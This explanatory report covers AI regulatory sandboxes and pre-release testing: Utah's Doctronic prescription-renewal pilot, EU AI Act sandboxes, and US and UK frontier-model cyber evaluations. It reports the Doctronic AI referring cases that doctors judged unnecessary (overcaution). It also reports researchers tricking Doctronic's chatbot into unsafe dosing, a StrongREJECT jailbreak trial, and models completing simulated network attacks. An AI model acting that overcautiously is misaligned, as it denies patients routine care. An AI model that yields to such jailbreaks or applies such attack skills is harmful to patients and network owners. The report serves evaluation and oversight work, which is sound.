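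Phase three's reviews would be slow to catch serious problems. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are wrong. A review of 50 renewals has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors, and a review of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance. Sampling at this rate can detect a general decline in quality over several months, but it will miss most individual errors.

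### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026, all from phase one. Two press accounts, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, report the percentages. They are easy to misread because they refer to different groups of cases, so the last column converts them to a common scale.

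| Figure | What it measures | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | Requests in which the AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| 91% | Recommended renewals that the first doctor approved | 655 |
| 97% | Recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor approved | 698 |
| 28% | Requests that the AI passed to a doctor | 280 |
| 69% | Of these, cases in which the doctor agreed that the AI should have done so | 193 |
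| 31% | Of these, cases in which the doctor found the AI overly cautious | 87 |

The gap between 91 and 97 per cent comes from renewals that the first doctor did not approve, usually because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed these renewals and judged about two-thirds of them appropriate. The 97 per cent therefore counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Only renewals that the first doctor had not approved went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the figure.

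Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. This explains some of it, but probably not all. If each doctor objected to a random 9 per cent of renewals, both would object to the same renewal about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.09 × 0.09). In the pilot, both objected in about 3 per cent of cases, nearly four times as often. The first doctor's objection may have swayed the second, but if not, the pattern suggests that some renewals had a real problem.

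The state told the licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages don't establish this. To find out how often doctors agree with each other, two of them would have to review the same cases independently, including the ones the first doctor approved.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, which affects how precise the 91 per cent figure is. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 84 to 95 per cent if the figure came from 100 recommended renewals, and about 89 to 93 per cent if it came from 1,000.

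Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in almost a third of the cases it passed to them. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to change it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients an unnecessary consultation, but the system would also approve cases that the current version passes to doctors. The 91 per cent figure would not apply to the retuned system, which doctors would need to check again.

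After about three months, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and none ranked higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

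### What the doctors could miss

In phase one, a doctor approved every renewal before the patient got the drug, so the clean safety record reflects the AI and the doctor together. Phase two removes this prior approval, which could stop a bad renewal before it harmed the patient.

Three months is also too short for many of the relevant harms to appear. A patient who received a 90-day supply on the first day of the pilot would only just have finished it by the end. Someone taking metformin for diabetes may feel well while their kidneys slowly deteriorate, which can make the drug unsafe. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told reporters that he often finds patients' medical situations have changed when he sees them after six months. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm that it learns of, but not to follow up with patients. The company's final report is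 due within 30 days of the end of the agreement, so a patient who renewed for 90 days in the last week would still be taking the pills at that point.

The reviewing doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient left something out, or the chatbot never asked about it, the doctor might see no problem and approve the renewal. Doctors who review recommendations that are usually right may also become less critical, as the AI Airlock's workshop participants feared. A stricter design would give doctors the patient's full record and hide the AI's recommendation until they had made their own decision.

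The doctors work for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high rate of agreement, though their 9 per cent rate of objection suggests that they did not approve renewals without scrutiny. The company itself produced the published figures. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which is due to include checking the data Doctronic reported.

Little evidence existed before the launch either. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Nobody had independently reviewed the study, and it tested urgent-care diagnosis and treatment, which reveals little about whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner for another three months. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that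 Utah should have demanded data on renewals before allowing the launch.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that outside researchers tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, and the Utah pilot has some separate safeguards. The office concluded that these safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and block the dispensing of controlled substances. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that someone will talk the chatbot into prescribing opioids, but it doesn't address the more ordinary risk that a patient will give an honest but incomplete account.

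### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because it is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

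The state refused the next day, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and it included many of their suggestions. The state also criticised the members for writing the letter outside a public meeting. It said the board's role was advisory, but offered to share the pilot's data and involve the board in vetting future proposals. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 21 May the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and hold another meeting with the office.

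Full review by doctors was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not justify phase two, when the AI's renewals will reach pharmacies without that review. Other organisations focused on phase two. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals need individual judgement and are not a low-risk administrative task. By contrast, the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the doctors' review of the first patients.

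### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic did not need to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. It does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's note that the patient should stop taking something. The office considered three options in its May memorandum:

- **A firm requirement.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or, failing that, if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a doctor.
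- **Encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, but patients could decline both and would be asked why.
- **No change.**

The office recommended encouragement rather than a firm requirement. It argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. A requirement could also exclude the people with the most to gain. The office cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Missed medication is estimated to cause around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though the pilot has not yet shown that it gets more people to take their medicine.

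The office acknowledged the weakness of this comparison. An emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's renewals are also mostly for long-term illness, where past records are most useful.

The office also argued that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs for which they matter most. This is harder to accept, because the same memorandum proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. All four drugs were on the list. If a renewal needs recent test results, the patient's record is the obvious place for Doctronic to get them.

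The memorandum did propose other protections for riskier drugs. Patients on the three blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, other medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and any worrying answer would send them to a doctor. They would also see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that. These rules address some of the risks Smith had raised. In later slides for the board, the state listed better requirements on health records and continuity of care among its improvements to the pilot.

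Comparing patients who renew through Doctronic with similar patients who renew in the usual way would settle the argument, if both groups were followed long enough to count hospital admissions and missed doses. The agreement doesn't require this comparison, and without it the state can learn how often doctors agree with the AI, but not whether patients do better or worse than they would have otherwise.

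### Stricter terms for later pilots

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after it has gained acceptance, without facing the same scrutiny again. TechTarget reports that she also found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. Utah has expanded the wider programme, approving two more renewal services, Legion Health and August AI, and, in October 2026, a pilot in which AI writes new prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the company running the pilot, Nolla Health, offers acne treatment from $4.99 a month.

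The newer terms are stricter, however. Nolla's AI may prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. In the first stage, two independent doctors licensed in Utah must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the doctors and the AI have agreed at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, and every patient the rules exclude has been screened out. Any severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and brings back full review. Outside auditors also examine the records and test the safeguards.

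A pass mark needs to define whose agreement counts. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95 per cent test if only the first doctor's agreement counted (91 per cent), but would pass if agreement from either doctor was enough (97 per cent).

### The federal SANDBOX Act

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software nationally, and Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought its permission. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, while some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority.

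A bill in Congress, the SANDBOX Act, would allow similar waivers of federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced it in September 2025. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming the rule it wants waived and explaining the risks to health, safety and consumers and how it would reduce them. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Companies would have to report harmful incidents, and Congress would receive regular reports to help it decide which rules to change permanently.

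Cruz argues that rules written for older technology keep useful products off the market, and that the United States needs room to experiment to stay ahead of China. He stresses that companies in the sandbox would still have to obey the law in other respects. Public Citizen opposes the bill, arguing that companies with unproven products should not be excused from rules that protect the public. Critics also object that the White House could overrule an agency that refused a waiver.

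Utah's scheme is more cautious about both duration and control. Its exemptions can last at most three years, including extensions, and no pilot can start without the regulator's agreement. But the doctors who advise the licensing division found out about the Doctronic agreement only after the launch, even though the division had signed it more than two months earlier.

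## The EU AI Act's sandboxes and testing in real conditions

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives companies in a sandbox more leeway than the MHRA did but less than Utah does. The Act's rules still apply inside a sandbox, but a company can't be fined for breaking them if it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith.

The Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, and AI safety components in some medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In most cases the provider does this check itself and needs no licence, so a sandbox offers most companies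 advice on a judgement they would otherwise make alone.

### From application to exit report

Joining a sandbox is voluntary and, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), is not limited to high-risk systems. The Act leaves much of the procedure to an implementing act, a set of detailed binding rules from the European Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, those rules must ensure that authorities answer applicants within three months and charge small companies nothing, apart from exceptional costs. Participation must also have the same legal effect in every member state.

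Two German federal authorities and the state of Hesse rehearsed the sandbox process in 2025 with two medical device companies. Their final report, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), recommends accepting only companies with a legal question that a lawyer could not easily settle and that matters to others in the market. The companies should also have software that is ready to test but that they can still change.

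The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. Under the amended law, this plan also covers any testing in real conditions (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). During the tests, the authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on whether the company's measures against them work. It can suspend or end the tests if the company cannot deal with a significant risk. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority takes part. For some projects of substantial public interest, in areas such as public health or transport, the company may reuse personal data that it or others lawfully collected for another purpose.

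At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use the report as evidence in its conformity assessment. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the assessor must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent". A company that does its own assessment has no outside procedure to speed up, so the report is mainly useful later, if an authority questions the assessment.

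According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the exit report confirms that the company has worked through the requirements considered in the sandbox, which may be only some of those that apply. The report is not a certificate, so a hospital that buys the product would need to check which requirements it covers and whether anyone tested the software.

### Fines and liability

The protection from fines covers breaches of the AI Act. It extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

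The promise of protection from fines adds little under the AI Act itself. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems begin when the provider puts the system on the market, and a sandbox comes before that, so a company testing its software in a laboratory already has few AI Act fines to fear. The promise could matter a great deal under data protection law, which applies as soon as a company processes personal data, even during development. However, its legal force there is uncertain. The AI Act also states that it does not affect the powers of data protection authorities, which may include a duty to act on breaches.

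The company remains liable for any harm its experiment causes to others. If a system under test wrongly stopped someone's benefit payments, that person could still seek compensation under ordinary liability rules. Where liability depends on fault, a court might treat compliance with the sandbox plan as evidence of reasonable care, but the Act does not guarantee this.

### Testing on the public without a sandbox

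Providers have also been able to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. In July, the European Union adopted a regulation that extended this option from the Act's list of sensitive uses to AI in products such as medical devices. The test does not count as putting the system on the market, so the provider does not have to complete a conformity assessment first. The Act's bans still apply.

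artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the provider to submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified staff must oversee the system and be able to reverse or disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions.

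People who take part must give informed consent beforehand. Article 61 of the Act requires the provider to explain the purpose of the test, its expected duration, any inconvenience and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently. The main exception is for the police, who may proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must not harm the people concerned, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

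The authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections of the test, remotely or on site. The provider must report serious incidents, fix the cause immediately or suspend the test, and inform the authority of the final outcome. The provider is liable for any damage, as it is in a sandbox.

### What testing in real conditions can show

For example, the provider of a system that recommends whether to approve housing benefit claims could run it on thousands of old claims in a laboratory and count how often its recommendations are wrong. An inspector watching the system in use at a benefits office could also see what caseworkers do with a wrong recommendation, whether they read a claim less carefully after the software has processed it, and whether claimants understand a refusal well enough to challenge it.

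The rules that protect participants also affect what the test can measure. People with complicated circumstances may be more likely to refuse to take part, and the system may make more mistakes on their claims. Suppose that 30 per cent of claimants refuse, and that the system would get 6 per cent of their claims wrong, compared with 2 per cent for those who agree. The test would find an error rate of 2 per cent, but the rate among all claimants would be 3.2 per cent (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6). The right to deletion could have a similar effect, because the people the system treated worst may be the most likely to withdraw and have their data erased. Testers could at least count the refusals and withdrawals.

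The requirement for reversible outputs has limits too. A caseworker can reverse a wrongful refusal of a claim, but not an eviction that followed from it. Staff who know they are in a supervised test may also check the software more carefully than they will a year later.

Even the full 12 months allowed for a test outside a sandbox may be too short to detect slow changes in people's skills or habits, like those the Norwegian colonoscopy study looked for. A World Bank study of 73 financial sandboxes found that tests lasted from three months to two years, and more than two-thirds ran for at least a year. The AI Act sets no fixed time limit for sandboxes, so they are better suited to studying slow effects. Sandboxes also end with an exit report, which the law does not require for tests outside them. In those tests, what the authority learns about people depends heavily on what the provider chose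 to measure.

### The position in late 2026

The July amendments gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a national sandbox running, a year longer than the original law allowed. Countries can share a sandbox or join an existing one. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may also open one at EU level for systems it supervises. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

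The implementing act was not ready when countries needed it. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026. In October 2026, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues still called it a draft in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. National authorities have therefore had to plan their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without final rules.

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025. Only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they intended to, and 16 had not disclosed their plans. The count is more than a year old, and Spain's first sandbox has since closed.

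The new deadline leaves companies little time to benefit from a sandbox. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the requirements for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company with recruitment software that applied at once and waited three months for an answer would have one month left before the requirements applied.

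### Spain's first sandbox

Spain opened its sandbox in April 2025, well before the law required one, and Marcelin reports that it began with 12 high-risk systems. The sandbox closed in June 2026, after 11 of the systems had completed it. The programme received 44 applications, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally were checked for compliance with the Act.

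The Spanish sandbox's main public product is a set of guides. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published two introductory guides, 13 technical ones on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, and checklists for each obligation. Companies that never joined the sandbox can use them too. But the agency wrote them while the European technical standards were unfinished, and said it would revise them once the AI Act amendments passed.

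The sandbox reveals much less about the systems themselves. The ministry's closing announcement does not include test results, what any company changed, or how people fared when using its product. The 11 systems received diplomas, but customers can learn little from a diploma without results. The MHRA, by contrast, published enough about the products in its sandbox for readers to see the weaknesses in their results. The Spanish agency plans new sandboxes under a national AI bill that the government approved in May 2026.

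### A chatbot that became harder to trick

Buscemi and colleagues describe in more technical detail a smaller trial of an Italian startup's chatbot. The chatbot uses a language model to help organisations write data protection impact assessments, which are formal analyses of the risks of processing personal data. It works in English, French and Italian. The trial was part of EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots. The EUSAIR consortium supervised the trial in place of a national authority and supplied the legal experts. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where several of the paper's authors work, tested the chatbot.

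One test used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. The other compared how well the chatbot completed impact assessments with different underlying models and in different languages. In the first StrongREJECT run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded, according to the paper. The startup's product manager and developer added guardrails, and the chatbot resisted the attacks better in a later run. Legal experts then considered the remaining risk, and the test report became an appendix to the exit report.

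This is the sort of result a sandbox should produce, since the company found a weakness and reduced it before the product reached the market. But the paper doesn't give the success rate of the attacks before or after the change, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was. It also doesn't show how well the chatbot would resist new attacks. StrongREJECT's prompts are public, and a guardrail can block familiar attacks but still let through a slightly different one. The trial didn't examine whether people write better impact assessments with the chatbot, or whether they accept its drafts without enough thought.

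The paper's main subject is software that collects results from different testing tools in a common format, so that regulators can compare them. The trial used only part of this software and produced none of the tamper-evident logs that would let a regulator check whether anyone had altered the results. Buscemi and colleagues also warn that a provider with influence over the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving some out. Their software records the selection, so the regulator can see what nobody tested, but it doesn't settle who should choose the tests.

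### Capacity, incentives and feedback

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges for member states: capacity, coordination and making sandboxes attractive to providers.

A regulator can give legal guidance with the kind of staff it already has, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) argues that it must hire or contract experts for technical testing. Such testing also requires suitable data. The German rehearsal included no technical testing because neither company had test data it could lawfully use. Without experts and data, a sandbox may amount to a series of meetings about the law. These meetings cannot reveal how often a product fails, but they can still be useful to companies such as the two in Germany, which had to comply with the AI Act, medical device law and data protection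 law at once.

Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that providers may choose the least demanding sandbox. Mutual recognition makes this more tempting, because an exit report from a lenient authority must have the same legal effect as one from a strict authority. A common minimum set of tests would reduce the problem, but would be hard to design for products as different as a benefits system and a medical device.

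Companies may also decide that joining isn't worth the effort. The protection from fines covers little, they remain liable, and testing outside a sandbox can be quicker. Companies in the German rehearsal wanted more than the authorities could offer, because officials may explain what they expect but may not act as a company's lawyers. The postponed requirements weaken the incentive further. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a company can sell many high-risk systems without meeting the AI Act's requirements for them, if other laws allow it.

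Regulators' findings may not reach many people either. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Authorities must send annual reports to the AI Office and to the board of national regulators, but they can publish abstracts instead of the full reports. Article 57 does not require them to send their findings to the organisations that write technical standards. This gap is serious because the law presumes that a product that follows the official European standards meets the requirements they cover. If a sandbox found that a common accuracy test missed an important type of error, a standard might keep recommending that test. The Bundesnetzagentur concluded that governments still need to specify how findings should reach authorities and policymakers.

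Older experiments show that testing under relaxed rules and close supervision can work. In 2004 the Philippine central bank let two telecommunications companies try out mobile money this way. Five years later, it issued formal guidelines on electronic money.

### What financial sandboxes did for firms

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for longer than AI regulators, so their experience is the best available guide to the effects of joining one. Marcelin reports that studies suggest financial sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in financial technology. A startup that struggles to raise money because investors fear regulatory trouble could therefore benefit from an AI sandbox even if the regulator waives no rules.

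The investment figures may overstate the effect of taking part, because regulators choose the participants and may favour well-prepared companies, which would attract more investors anyway. A convincing study would compare participants with similar companies that applied and were narrowly rejected, or that joined later.

Marcelin also lists safer products among the potential benefits of sandboxes, but legal certainty and investment do not measure consumer protection. Investors may back a company because they expect it to profit, whether or not its customers are better off. To find out whether sandboxes protect consumers, researchers would have to compare complaints, financial losses and compensation among customers of participating and non-participating firms. For AI sandboxes, they would similarly have to follow the people affected by the systems, for example by counting how many were wrongly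 refused benefits and recording how long each error took to correct.

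## US government testing of frontier models before release

The US government tests the general-purpose models that AI products are built on, sometimes before anyone outside the company has used them, whereas the sandboxes in Britain, Utah and the European Union start with a product and its intended use. The US testers mainly want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a chemical or biological weapon.

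A centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, leads the unclassified testing. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and the centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the work described here appeared under the name CAISI.

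### From agreements to an executive order

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. The centre announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

Under these agreements the government can test a model before and after its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that companies often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, that experts from other agencies may take part, and that some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It could not block a release, though the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models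 with US government* (2026) suggested that CAISI's reviews might influence how and when a model came out.

By then the White House wanted a more formal system. On 7 April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from general release. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days with the most capable models, according to PPC Land. Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

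The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. Participation is voluntary for companies, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

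The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to *other trusted partners*, although news reports usually describe this as a period before public release. The government's access could therefore end well before the public gets the model, and could last much less than 30 days.

Agencies had until the start of August to design the framework for this testing. They met the deadline, but the White House decided to share it only with participating companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains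 hidden*.

### How a capability test works

To find out whether a new model could break into a company's network, testers use stand-in tasks, since they can't let it attack a real company. One common task is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests a particular skill. A cyber range is more realistic because it simulates a whole network and requires the model to combine many steps. Both kinds of task should be new to the model, because if the solution was in its training data, the model may only be reproducing it.

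The testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the results. They also try different instructions and decide how long the model may work. These choices all affect the score. A high score is fairly easy to interpret if the model didn't cheat, but a low score may mean only that the testers gave up too soon.

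Testers also need something to compare a score with. They can run older models on the same tasks under the same conditions, or estimate how long a human expert would take. They may also set a threshold score at which someone must act, for example by delaying the release or adding protections.

To test the safeguards, testers take the version the company plans to release and try to get it to do what it should refuse. This indicates how easily the safeguards fail, while the capability test with safeguards removed indicates how much damage the model could do if they failed. NIST published draft guidance on one part of the work, automated benchmarks, and took comments until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

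### A score of 45 out of 60

Chance matters more in these tests than is apparent from the headline scores. If a model solves 45 of 60 tasks, or 75 per cent, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be above a threshold of 80 per cent.

The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 75 per cent on 60 tasks, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/60), or about 0.056. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 86 per cent, and the 80 per cent threshold is well inside it. A model whose true rate was exactly 80 per cent would solve 45 or fewer of the 60 tasks about one time in five. If the score stayed at 75 per cent, testers would need roughly 290 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 80 per cent.

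Whether testers should treat this model as over the threshold after 60 tasks depends on which mistake they fear more. If they think missing a dangerous model is worse, they should treat it as over, because the upper estimate of 86 is above the threshold of 80. A company that wants to release the model would rather use the observed score of 75. Testers need to choose between the two measures before they see the results. Utah left a similar question open when it let Doctronic move to lighter review without setting a pass mark.

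Like the medical chatbot's 1,000 cases, the 60 tasks must also be a fair sample. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that each needs its own calculation. The second measure is the relevant one for a security threshold, because attackers won't be limited to the government's 60 tasks.

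### Britain's test of Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to CAISI, published a test of Mythos Preview, which had not gone on general release. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

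The institute also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. But the rate matters less here than whether the model succeeded at all, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

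The result also depended on the budget for each attempt, which was 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to keep improving with a larger budget. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of what Mythos Preview could do.

In another respect, the test may have overstated the model's ability, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. This failure is hard to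 interpret, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part and never properly attempted the industrial part.

That was out of date within about a month. The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally good models that each solved the range about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in four. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

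Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public on safety grounds, but in its account, the institute does not attribute that decision to its tests. The institute advised organisations that might be attacked to take measures such as applying security updates regularly and controlling who has access to what.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's most detailed evaluation of 2026 was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that was already public. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its weights, so anyone could download it and no government test could delay it. The evaluation is still worth examining because CAISI published enough to show how it reached its conclusion. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports results on nine benchmarks in five fields. Here are six of the results, as percentages of tasks solved.

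| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |

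DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro almost matched Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI wrote and has kept private, and by 17 points on the non-public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro's training data may have included material from public benchmarks, or DeepSeek may have chosen to report benchmarks that favored its model, but CAISI's results don't show which.

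To get a single measure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, each plus or minus about 28. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three times in four.

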